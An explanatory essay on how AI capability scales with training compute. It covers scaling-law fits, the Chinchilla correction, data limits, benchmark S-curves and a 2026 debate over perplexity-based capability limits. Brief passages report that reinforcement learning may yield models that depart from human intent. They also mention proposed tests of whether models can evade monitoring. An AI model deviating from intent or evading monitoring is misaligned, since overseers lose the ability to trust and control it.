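# Logarithmic returns to AI training compute: what each capability step costs and how spending cuts become delays

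## What a logarithmic return to compute means

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) train their models on large numbers of computer chips, and the models have improved as the amount of calculation has grown. Multiplying the calculation by ten tends to raise a model's test score by a fixed number of points, and another rise of the same size takes another tenfold increase. This fairly regular pattern is called a logarithmic return. Each further step in capability therefore costs a multiple of the one before. The pattern also limits the effect of a budget cut, since a developer that loses half its calculation gives up less than a third of the gain from a tenfold increase.

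### The basic quantities

A developer trains a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication. For language models, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb of about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

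Analysts who do not know these figures can instead multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice. In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI used both methods on AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and got 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by one and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ by the other. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably now passed 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 200 million times as much as AlexNet.

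Logarithms make such a range manageable. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise 10 to get it, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3 and that of 10²⁶ is 26. A tenfold step, also called an order of magnitude, adds 1 to the logarithm, while a doubling adds about 0.30 and a fivefold increase about 0.70. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 8.3 tenfold steps above AlexNet.

Researchers mainly measure the effect of training compute by loss and benchmark scores. Loss is a language model's average error in predicting the next token, or piece of text, and lower is better. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 10 percent, its loss on that token is 2.3, the negative natural logarithm of 0.1. A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of test questions that a model answers correctly.

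### The relation and its price

Written out, a logarithmic return is

S = a + b log₁₀(C)

where S is the score, C is the compute and b is the number of points that one tenfold step adds. The constant a sets the height of the line and depends on the units of C. It drops out of any comparison between two levels of compute:

S₂ − S₁ = b log₁₀(C₂ / C₁), and so C₂ / C₁ = 10^((S₂ − S₁) / b)

The gain in S depends only on the ratio of the two amounts of C, so a given gain always requires multiplying C by the same factor, wherever the developer starts.

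For example, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and fitted a line with a = 1,078 and b = 242. Here S is the Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, and C is the number of positions a program examines per second. Chess programs use this computing power during play rather than training, but the arithmetic is the same.

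| Positions per second | log₁₀ | Fitted Elo rating | Gain | Extra positions per second for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 1,804 | | |
| 10,000 | 4 | 2,046 | 242 | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2,288 | 242 | 90,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 2,530 | 242 | 900,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 7 | 2,772 | 242 | 9,000,000 |

On this line, doubling the search speed adds 73 points at any level, but an extra thousand positions per second adds 73 points to the program in the first row and only about a hundredth of a point to the one in the last. The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, used a similar figure, 200 points per tenfold increase, when they planned its hardware.

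People often confuse logarithmic returns with power laws, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. A power law gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the outcome by a constant factor, whereas a logarithmic return adds a constant amount. Loss follows a power law. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67, then 2.38, then 2.12. The drops shrink (0.33, 0.29, 0.26), but so slowly that over two or three steps an observer with noisy data would struggle to tell the power law from a logarithmic return.

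Thompson and colleagues fitted both the logarithmic form and the power law to their own data, and neither fits better in both games they examined. In chess, the logarithmic form accounts for 88 percent of the variation and the power law for 80 percent. In the board game Go, the logarithmic form accounts for 49 percent and the power law for 63 percent. The comparison is rough because one regression predicts the rating and the other its logarithm, but it is a reason to treat S = a + b log₁₀(C) as a good approximation over a limited range rather than a law of nature.

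Whether returns look logarithmic also depends on how capability is measured. The Elo scale is logarithmic, with a lead of 400 points corresponding to expected odds of ten to one. A gain of 242 points therefore multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about four, and plotting odds instead of ratings against compute would show a power law with an exponent of 0.6. Similarly, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) point out in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, has grown exponentially since 2019, alongside compute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether exponential growth in computing resources will bring linear growth in capability, exponential growth or something in between. That question is partly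 empirical, but the answer also depends on which measure of capability is used.

### Reading a logarithmic axis

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), opened with two scatter plots of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students. The left plot shows accuracy against training compute and the right plot shows it against compute used while answering, with compute on a logarithmic scale in both. The dots climb steadily from left to right, which at first sight looks like even progress.

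On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiplications. Five dots, each with ten times the compute of the one before, would be evenly spaced, say two centimetres apart. If the same dots are redrawn on an ordinary axis with the last one a metre from the origin, the fourth sits at ten centimetres, the third at one centimetre, the second at one millimetre, and the first too close to the edge to see. The line through them rises steeply at the left and then runs nearly flat for the remaining 90 centimetres.

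The name "log-x chart" for such pictures comes from Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), which contrasts them with the more familiar charts whose vertical axis is logarithmic. A logarithmic vertical axis makes explosive growth look modest, as in charts of Moore's law, the long-run doubling of transistors on a chip, and a logarithmic horizontal axis does the same to explosive cost. OpenAI also left the numbers off its horizontal axes, so a reader could see that more compute helped but could not work out b, the gain per tenfold increase in compute.

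Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so the straight stretch has to end. On a benchmark, it is the middle of an S-shaped curve. Forethought puts the part that looks straight at roughly 20 to 80 percent in experiments where a model simply tries each problem many times. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) account for the flattening in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* by fitting an S-curve in the logarithm of compute. A better method can shift the whole curve to the left, which reduces the compute needed for every score by the same factor, or make the curve steeper, which raises b. A steeper curve helps more when a developer wants a larger increase in score.

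### Three curves that look alike

Much confusion about AI progress comes from running together score against compute, compute against time, and score against time. Any two of them determine the third. Suppose compute grows by a factor g each year from a starting level C₀, so that C = C₀ × gᵗ after t years. Then

S = a + b log₁₀(C₀) + (b log₁₀ g) × t

and the score rises by the same b log₁₀ g points every year. Exponential growth in the input cancels the logarithm, and what is left is a straight line over time.

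Thompson and colleagues plotted all three curves for chess, so the curves can be checked against each other. Computing power grew by 38 percent a year, or 0.14 tenfold steps. At 242 points per step, that predicts a gain of 34 points a year. The programs gained 37.6, so compute growth alone nearly accounts for the trend. Better algorithms and differences between the samples could explain the remaining few points.

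Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, or 0.7 tenfold steps a year. With a logarithmic return, a score that gains b from each tenfold increase in compute would rise by 0.7b a year from this growth. If compute only doubled each year, the rise would fall to 0.3b. If compute stopped growing, the rise would stop too, even though the curve of score against compute had not changed. Anyone who extends a straight line of scores into the future is assuming, often without noticing, that compute will keep multiplying.

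The opposite mistake is to read b off a chart of scores over time, because the scores also reflect everything else that improved over the same period. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Dividing 14 by 0.7, the number of tenfold steps in training compute per year, suggests 20 points per step. But Epoch AI puts the pace for models without reasoning at only 6 points a year and reports no matching jump in the growth of training compute, so most of the difference probably comes from the methods.

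### Where the observation came from

OpenAI's 2018 analysis found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI remarked that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance in many domains, but it did not measure how performance changed with compute.

Kaplan and colleagues did so two years later. They trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, varied the amount of data and compute, and found that the loss followed smooth power laws, some across more than seven tenfold steps. They saw no sign of the trend bending at the upper end, but noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

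Thompson and colleagues also looked outside machine learning. They examined chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, and found in each that exponential increases in computing power had brought linear improvements. Ten times the computing power, for instance, cut the error in three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. The evidence is weaker for protein folding, which has only five data points, and for oil exploration, which covers one company, BP. Two quantities that both rise over several decades will also correlate whether or not one causes the other. Thompson and colleagues answer that engineers in these fields test the effect directly, for example by letting a forecast run longer than usual and checking whether it improves.

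By February 2025 the idea had become a premise of corporate strategy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". The resources he counted included training compute, data and the compute used to answer queries. He argued that the gains were valuable enough to justify exponentially growing investment.

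### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Compute is not the only thing that changes from year to year. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If A stands for that efficiency, relative to some starting year, the basic relation becomes

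S = a + b log₁₀(A × C) = a + b log₁₀(C) + b log₁₀(A)

If new methods each year halve the compute needed for a fixed result, effective compute doubles every year even on unchanged hardware. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), which gives this example, measured a doubling time of about nine months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. If efficiency tripled each year while compute grew fivefold, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year, or 1.18 tenfold steps, of which algorithms would contribute 0.48.

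The size of A is unsettled. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gain at about 6 times a year, with a range from 1 to 50. On its central estimate, better algorithms account for over half of the yearly rise in frontier capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found that progress shared across the field multiplied effective compute by only 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, while the training compute of the best-scoring models in its data rose nearly 5,000-fold. A may also not be a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9 times at an easy target for the loss and 29 times at a harder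 target that took more compute to reach.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses "effective compute" differently, to mean the amount of research work that AI models can do on a fixed stock of chips.

### From dollars to delay

Spending affects test scores through several steps. Price-performance, the amount of computation per dollar, determines how much compute the money buys. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year and the performance of AI chips per dollar 1.49-fold. Together these imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the observed rate, with most of the growth coming from higher spending. Algorithms then turn compute into effective compute, which lowers the loss, and a lower loss leads to higher scores and the ability to complete longer tasks.

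A spending cut leaves the developer with less compute than planned, which delays its models from reaching a given score by the time it takes to make up the missing growth. If algorithms improve at the same rate regardless of budget, they help make up the shortfall in the meantime. If researchers need compute to find and test better algorithms, the cut slows that progress too and lengthens the delay. Whitfill and colleagues make the second assumption in their model. Using OpenAI's projection of its own compute, they find that models able to complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability arrive seven years later than a simple extension of the trend would suggest.

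## How prediction error falls as training compute grows

The relationship between compute and loss is the best-measured link between spending and capability. Researchers can train hundreds of small models, record the loss of each and fit a curve to the results. The curve is a power law that levels off at a floor, the loss that would remain no matter how much compute was used. It approximates a logarithm only over a short range, because each equal reduction in loss requires a larger multiple of compute than the last.

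### The 2020 power law

Kaplan and colleagues wrote the loss as L = (C₀ / C)^0.050, where C is training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on how the developer splits text into tokens. The law applies when the model is the right size for the compute used and has plenty of training text. They fitted similar laws to the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.076, and to the amount of training text, with an exponent of 0.095.

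Because the exponent for compute is only 0.050, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute (2^(1/0.050) = 2²⁰). By the same calculation, halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters if model size were the only limit, or about 1,500 times as much text if data were.

This formula includes no minimum loss, but the actual loss cannot fall to zero because text is not fully predictable. If a sentence gives the month of a stranger's birth, even the best possible predictor can do little better than assign equal probability to all twelve months. Its average loss on that word is then the natural logarithm of 12, or about 2.5. Improving the model does not remove this kind of loss.

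### The Chinchilla formula

Two years later a team at DeepMind added the floor. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They described the results with the formula

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss of an ideal predictor of that text. The second term is the penalty for having a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for having trained it on a limited amount of text. The last two terms together make up the reducible loss.

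The formula was meant to show how to divide a budget between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments a model makes during training, which developers normally lower as a run nears its end. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for all their models, so the loss measured partway through a long run was higher than a short run with its own schedule would have achieved. This made training small models on modest amounts of text look less effective than it was. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also points out that the 2020 paper, unlike the 2022 paper, left the parameters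 that represent the vocabulary out of its count.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice on a model called Chinchilla, which gave the formula its usual name. It had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, used about the same amount of compute but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

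### Deriving the compute exponent

The formula contains N and D but not compute. To bring compute in, take the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND and ask which mix of N and D gives the lowest loss for a fixed C. At the best mix, moving a little compute from model size to data, or back, changes nothing. Setting the derivative to zero gives

αA / N^α = βB / D^β

Both penalties therefore shrink in step. Combined with ND = C/6, this means that N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting either one back into its own penalty term gives the same power of compute, so the loss of a well-proportioned model is

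L(C) = E + K × C^(−γ), with γ = αβ / (α + β)

where K is a constant. If α and β are equal, γ is half of either, because a developer has to split each increase in compute between a larger model and more text.

The 2022 fit had α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, so γ = 0.0966 / 0.6241 = 0.155. Many calculations use 0.154, which comes from the rounded exponents printed in the paper.

### The corrected fit

That fit turned out to be faulty. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) recovered data on 245 models from a chart in the original paper. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss from the dot's colour. They then dropped five outliers and fitted the formula again. Their values described the data much better than the original ones.

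Hoffmann's team confirmed the cause. Their program averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, so the fitting routine stopped before it found the best values. The printed paper also rounded β to 0.28, which by itself inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent. The early stop also explained why the paper's error bars were so narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that error bars that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, when the team had probably done fewer than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the analysis with a more exact reading of the chart and also got an interval more than forty times as wide as the published one.

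*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives a third fit, to a different collection of web text, assuming that α and β are equal. The compute exponents in the second-to-last column follow from the derivation above.

| Fit | Floor E | α | β | Compute exponent γ | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.155 | about 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 | about 20 |
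| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.87 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.176 | about 20 |

The ratio in the last column is for a budget the size of Gopher's or Chinchilla's. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which doesn't match the ratio from the faulty fit. The practical advice to grow model size and data together still holds after the correction, but the compute exponent changes, and 0.18 is a better figure than the 0.15 that people often quote.

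On the corrected fit, Gopher's loss was about 0.18 above the floor and Chinchilla's about 0.16. The gap is small, but a well-proportioned model could have matched Gopher's loss with half the compute.

The correction also helps reconcile the 2022 results with those from 2020. When loss has a floor, the curve of total loss on logarithmic axes flattens as compute grows. On the corrected fit, the slope is about 0.05 near 10²⁰ FLOP, a compute level within the range Kaplan and colleagues studied, and below 0.01 at 10²⁶ FLOP. Their straight line may have been part of a curve that had not yet visibly bent. This comparison is rough because the two teams used different text and counted compute differently.

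None of these fits is a safe guide far outside its data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to the runs in the original collection that used less compute, then used it to predict the runs that used more, up to 50 times larger. The formula had described the full collection well, but its predictions were poor, and they got worse as the gap in compute widened. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, treats the power law as a local description rather than a universal theorem. Uncertainty about the floor is a particular weakness, because the corrected fit, extended to 10²⁶ FLOP, puts a model's loss only 0.06 above the floor, and the floor's standard error is 0.03.

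### What equal cuts in loss cost

When the fit includes a floor, the sensible measure is the compute needed to halve the reducible loss, the part above the floor. Compute must grow by a factor of 2^(1/γ), which is 88 with the 2022 exponent of 0.155 (90 with the rounded 0.154) and 49 with the corrected 0.178. Both factors are far below the million for halving the total loss without a floor, but they measure a different change. On the corrected fit, halving the reducible loss from 0.40 to 0.20 lowers the total loss by only 9 percent, from 2.22 to 2.02.

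Breaking that halving into four equal cuts shows how the power law differs from a logarithm. A cut from R₁ to R₂ multiplies the compute required by (R₁ / R₂)^(1/γ). The last column shows a true logarithm with the same initial compute multiplier as the corrected fit.

| Reducible loss | Compute multiplied by (2022 fit) | Compute multiplied by (corrected fit) | Compute multiplied by (true logarithm) |
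|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.35 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.35 to 0.30 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.30 to 0.25 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.25 to 0.20 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Whole halving | 88 | 49 | 20 |

The logarithm is still fairly accurate after one cut in error, but after four it understates the compute needed by more than half. On the corrected fit, the table runs from about 3 × 10²¹ to about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a range that the largest training runs exceeded years ago. The same cut takes even more compute closer to the floor. Going from 0.10 to 0.05 above the floor is another halving, so that single cut of 0.05 multiplies compute by 49.

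Progress by more useful measures need not slow at the same rate. A 0.05 cut in loss may matter more near the floor than far above it, and how loss relates to test scores is a separate question.

### When text runs short

These figures assume that the supply of text grows with compute. On the corrected fit, a well-proportioned run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have about a trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens, and each tenfold increase in compute would require about three times as much text. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would therefore need roughly 150 trillion tokens. The 2020 advice called for less than twice as much text per tenfold increase, which is one reason data looked like a smaller obstacle then. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that larger, high-quality datasets would play a key role in further scaling.

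If the text runs out, D stops growing and the penalty B / D^β stops shrinking. A developer can still enlarge the model, but the data penalty then acts as a second floor on top of the first. Suppose a developer can find no more than the 16 trillion tokens that suit a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and puts all further compute into parameters. The corrected fit then gives:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor, ample text | Loss above the floor, text capped at 16 trillion tokens |
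|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 10²⁷ | 0.042 | 0.045 |
| 10²⁸ | 0.028 | 0.037 |
| 10²⁹ | 0.018 | 0.033 |

The first tenfold increase in compute past the data limit reduces loss nearly as much as earlier ones did. By the third, a tenfold increase removes only one tenth of the remaining reducible loss instead of one third. A data shortage would therefore bend the curve gradually, and an observer could easily miss it for the first step or so.

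These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast, since none of the original experiments used more than 500 billion tokens. The formula also assumes that the model never sees the same text twice. Developers can reuse text or generate more with models, but the Chinchilla experiments don't show how much either would help. Text quality also affects the calculation. Besiroglu and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that better data lowers the number of tokens a model needs per parameter.

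### Are these returns poor?

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the returns to training compute are poor. He defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. With the 2020 exponent, compute then has to rise as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists generally call a problem tractable if the computation it requires grows as a fixed power of what they ask for. A 20th power meets that definition, but the powers they encounter in practice rarely exceed 3. Ord thinks better algorithms do not solve the problem, because they shift the curve without changing its steepness.

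Ord also noticed that the curve in the Chinchilla paper is not quite straight on logarithmic axes, and took the bend as a sign of scaling even worse than a 20th power. This is correct for the total loss, and the floor makes the scaling worse than Ord suggested. At 10²² FLOP the corrected fit gives a loss of 2.14, of which 1.82 is the floor, so no amount of compute could halve the total.

But the floor also weakens the case for using the total loss, because the part that no model can remove is a property of the text, and it seems odd to count it against the return on compute. If accuracy is measured as the reciprocal of the reducible loss, doubling it takes 49 times the compute, so compute rises as roughly the 5.6th power of accuracy. That is still steep. Statisticians consider averaging random samples slow, yet it takes only four times the samples to halve the error. Ord's conclusion therefore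 still holds when the floor is excluded, although the exponent drops from 20 to roughly 5.6.

The reciprocal of the total loss is a poor measure of accuracy. On the corrected fit, it can never exceed 1/1.82, or 0.55, and a run of 10²¹ FLOP already reaches 0.43. It also depends on the test text. Adding strings of random digits to the test set would raise every model's loss and shrink the apparent differences between models, even though the models had not changed.

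Loss is more naturally read as a probability, because a model with a loss of L gives the correct next token a probability of e^(−L), as a geometric average. In Ord's example, where a million times the compute cuts the loss from 6 to 3, that probability rises from 0.25 percent to 5 percent. Accuracy therefore rises 20-fold when measured by probability, though it only doubles when measured by loss. Small differences also compound over a passage. Cutting the loss by 0.05 per token makes the correct version of a 100-token passage about 150 times as likely, because e⁵ is about 148.

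Compute is still expensive under these alternatives, but they show that "poor" is partly a judgment about units. Ord's strongest evidence avoids this problem by comparing the models directly. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each brought an obvious improvement, and by Ord's figures each used about 70 times as much compute as the one before. On the corrected fit, a 70-fold increase slightly more than halves the reducible loss. Forethought's essay acknowledges that the practical value of AI may grow much faster than these measures of quality. If so, a very expensive step could still pay for itself.

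### Loss as a limit on capability

In late 2026 the loss curve became part of an argument over how to slow AI development. On November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published internal loss figures, which companies usually keep secret. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a measure that all developers could share. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, and it expresses the model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely choices. A perplexity of 2 means the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, that of a coin toss. Developers would commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first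 limit should be. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on November 30 OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called more broadly for agreed limits on AI capability, with safeguards required before each increase.

OpenAI's figures are logarithms of perplexity, so they are ordinary losses. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. These numbers are far below the Chinchilla floor of 1.82 because OpenAI measures them on different text, split into different tokens.

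The compute needed to reach that range depends heavily on the floor for OpenAI's test text, which outsiders do not know. With the corrected exponent of 0.178 and unchanged methods, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about 6 times the compute if the floor were 0.50 and about 25 times if it were 0.60.

The figures also plot loss against time rather than compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Better methods may explain much of such a fall. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, well under what outsiders had assumed. A limit on training compute would let progress from better methods continue,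 while a limit on loss would restrain it, at least in the first stage of training.

Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the company's answer on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

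The most serious drawback is that loss describes a model only after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
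|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models gained 22 points with almost no change in loss. A loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also improved at nearly equal losses, scoring 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

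Kaplan's other two objections concern how companies would respond to a limit. They could change their training so that the measured loss got worse while the model stayed as capable, with almost no downside. They could also shift effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Anthropic has evidence linking flawed reinforcement-learning tasks to some recent incidents.

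Companies' losses would be hard to compare even if every company reported them honestly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their losses per token are 1.54 and 1.18, and the second would seem much closer to a limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this, and OpenAI staff replied that this would be easy. Agreeing on which text to test on is harder. Ord objected that OpenAI tests on code, which recent models see more of in training, so part of the fall in loss may reflect the greater emphasis on code.

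In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss per unit of text and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall. The results were similar whether the test text was code or web pages, which counts against Ord's objection. If the same held at the leading companies, a strict limit on loss would cut the pace of progress by about half. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, and the true effect could well be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would have good reason to put more into the later stages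 of training.

Kaplan would keep publishing loss but add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman preferred to limit compute directly. He argued that companies under a capability limit would keep accumulating better algorithms and could advance suddenly once the limit ended.

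## How compute turns into benchmark scores and longer tasks

A lower loss is useful only if it lets a model answer more questions or finish longer tasks. As compute multiplies, the score on a single benchmark follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly at first, then in a nearly straight line, then slowly again as it approaches 100 percent. Researchers avoid that ceiling by combining many benchmarks into one scale or by measuring how long a task a model can complete. On the combined scale, capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. Task length rises faster. By most estimates, a model trained with ten times the compute can complete tasks three to five times as long.

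### Why scores follow an S-curve

A benchmark contains questions of varying difficulty. A model far too weak for the benchmark gets nearly all of them wrong, and a modest improvement barely changes its score. Once the model is about capable enough for the typical question, each improvement lets it answer many more, and the score rises quickly. Near the top, the score rises slowly again because only the hardest questions are left.

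The usual formula for this shape is the logistic curve:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−q(x − x₀)))

Here s is the score as a fraction, x is the base-10 logarithm of compute, x₀ is the value of x at which the model scores 50 percent, and q sets the steepness. The slope at any point is q × s × (1 − s), which peaks at q/4 when the score is 50 percent. At scores of 20 or 80 percent the slope is still 64 percent of that maximum, so the curve looks straight between them. At 95 percent the slope falls to 19 percent of the maximum.

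The curve is simpler in terms of odds, the number of right answers per wrong answer. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by the same factor, e^q. The gain in points shrinks near the top only because few wrong answers are left to correct.

### What a tenfold step bought on GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult four-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. In early 2025 Epoch AI compared models' scores on it with estimates of their training compute. Below 10²⁴ FLOP, most models did no better than the 25 percent expected from guessing, and some did worse because they formatted their answers incorrectly. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, scores rose by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute. On the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, the rise was about 17 points, but the data were much noisier. Qwen2.5-72B scored 58 percent there, while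 Llama 3.1-405B scored 45 percent with about five times the compute.

These slopes probably overstate the effect of compute alone, because the models with the most compute also tended to be newer and to use better methods. Comparing two models from the same family reduces this problem. Llama 3.1-405B used 4.8 times the compute of Llama 3.1-70B and scored 51 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 45 percent for the smaller model. That is about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, but this estimate is also imprecise because each score has a standard error of 2 to 3 points.

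Leading models passed 90 percent on GPQA Diamond in late 2025, and the benchmark can no longer separate them well. A logistic curve shows how expensive that last stretch would be if compute had to pay for all of it. Take a benchmark with no guessing floor that gains 12 points per tenfold step at its midpoint, so that q = 4 × 0.12 = 0.48. Going from 50 to 60 percent raises the odds from 1 to 1.5. That takes ln(1.5) / 0.48 = 0.84 tenfold steps, or 7 times the compute. The same calculation gives the other rows:

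| Score | Tenfold steps | Compute multiplied by | Multiple if the line stayed straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 0.84 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| 60% to 70% | 0.92 | 8.3 | 6.8 |
| 70% to 80% | 1.12 | 13 | 6.8 |
| 80% to 90% | 1.69 | 49 | 6.8 |
| 85% to 95% | 2.52 | about 330 | 6.8 |

The straight line is a good approximation up to about 70 percent but is badly wrong above 80. The largest compute multiples also depend heavily on the assumptions. If the curve starts at 25 percent, the score from guessing, and still gains 12 points per step in its middle, going from 85 to 95 percent takes about 90 times the compute instead of 330. Mistakes in the answer key increase the compute needed, because they can keep even a perfect model below 100 percent.

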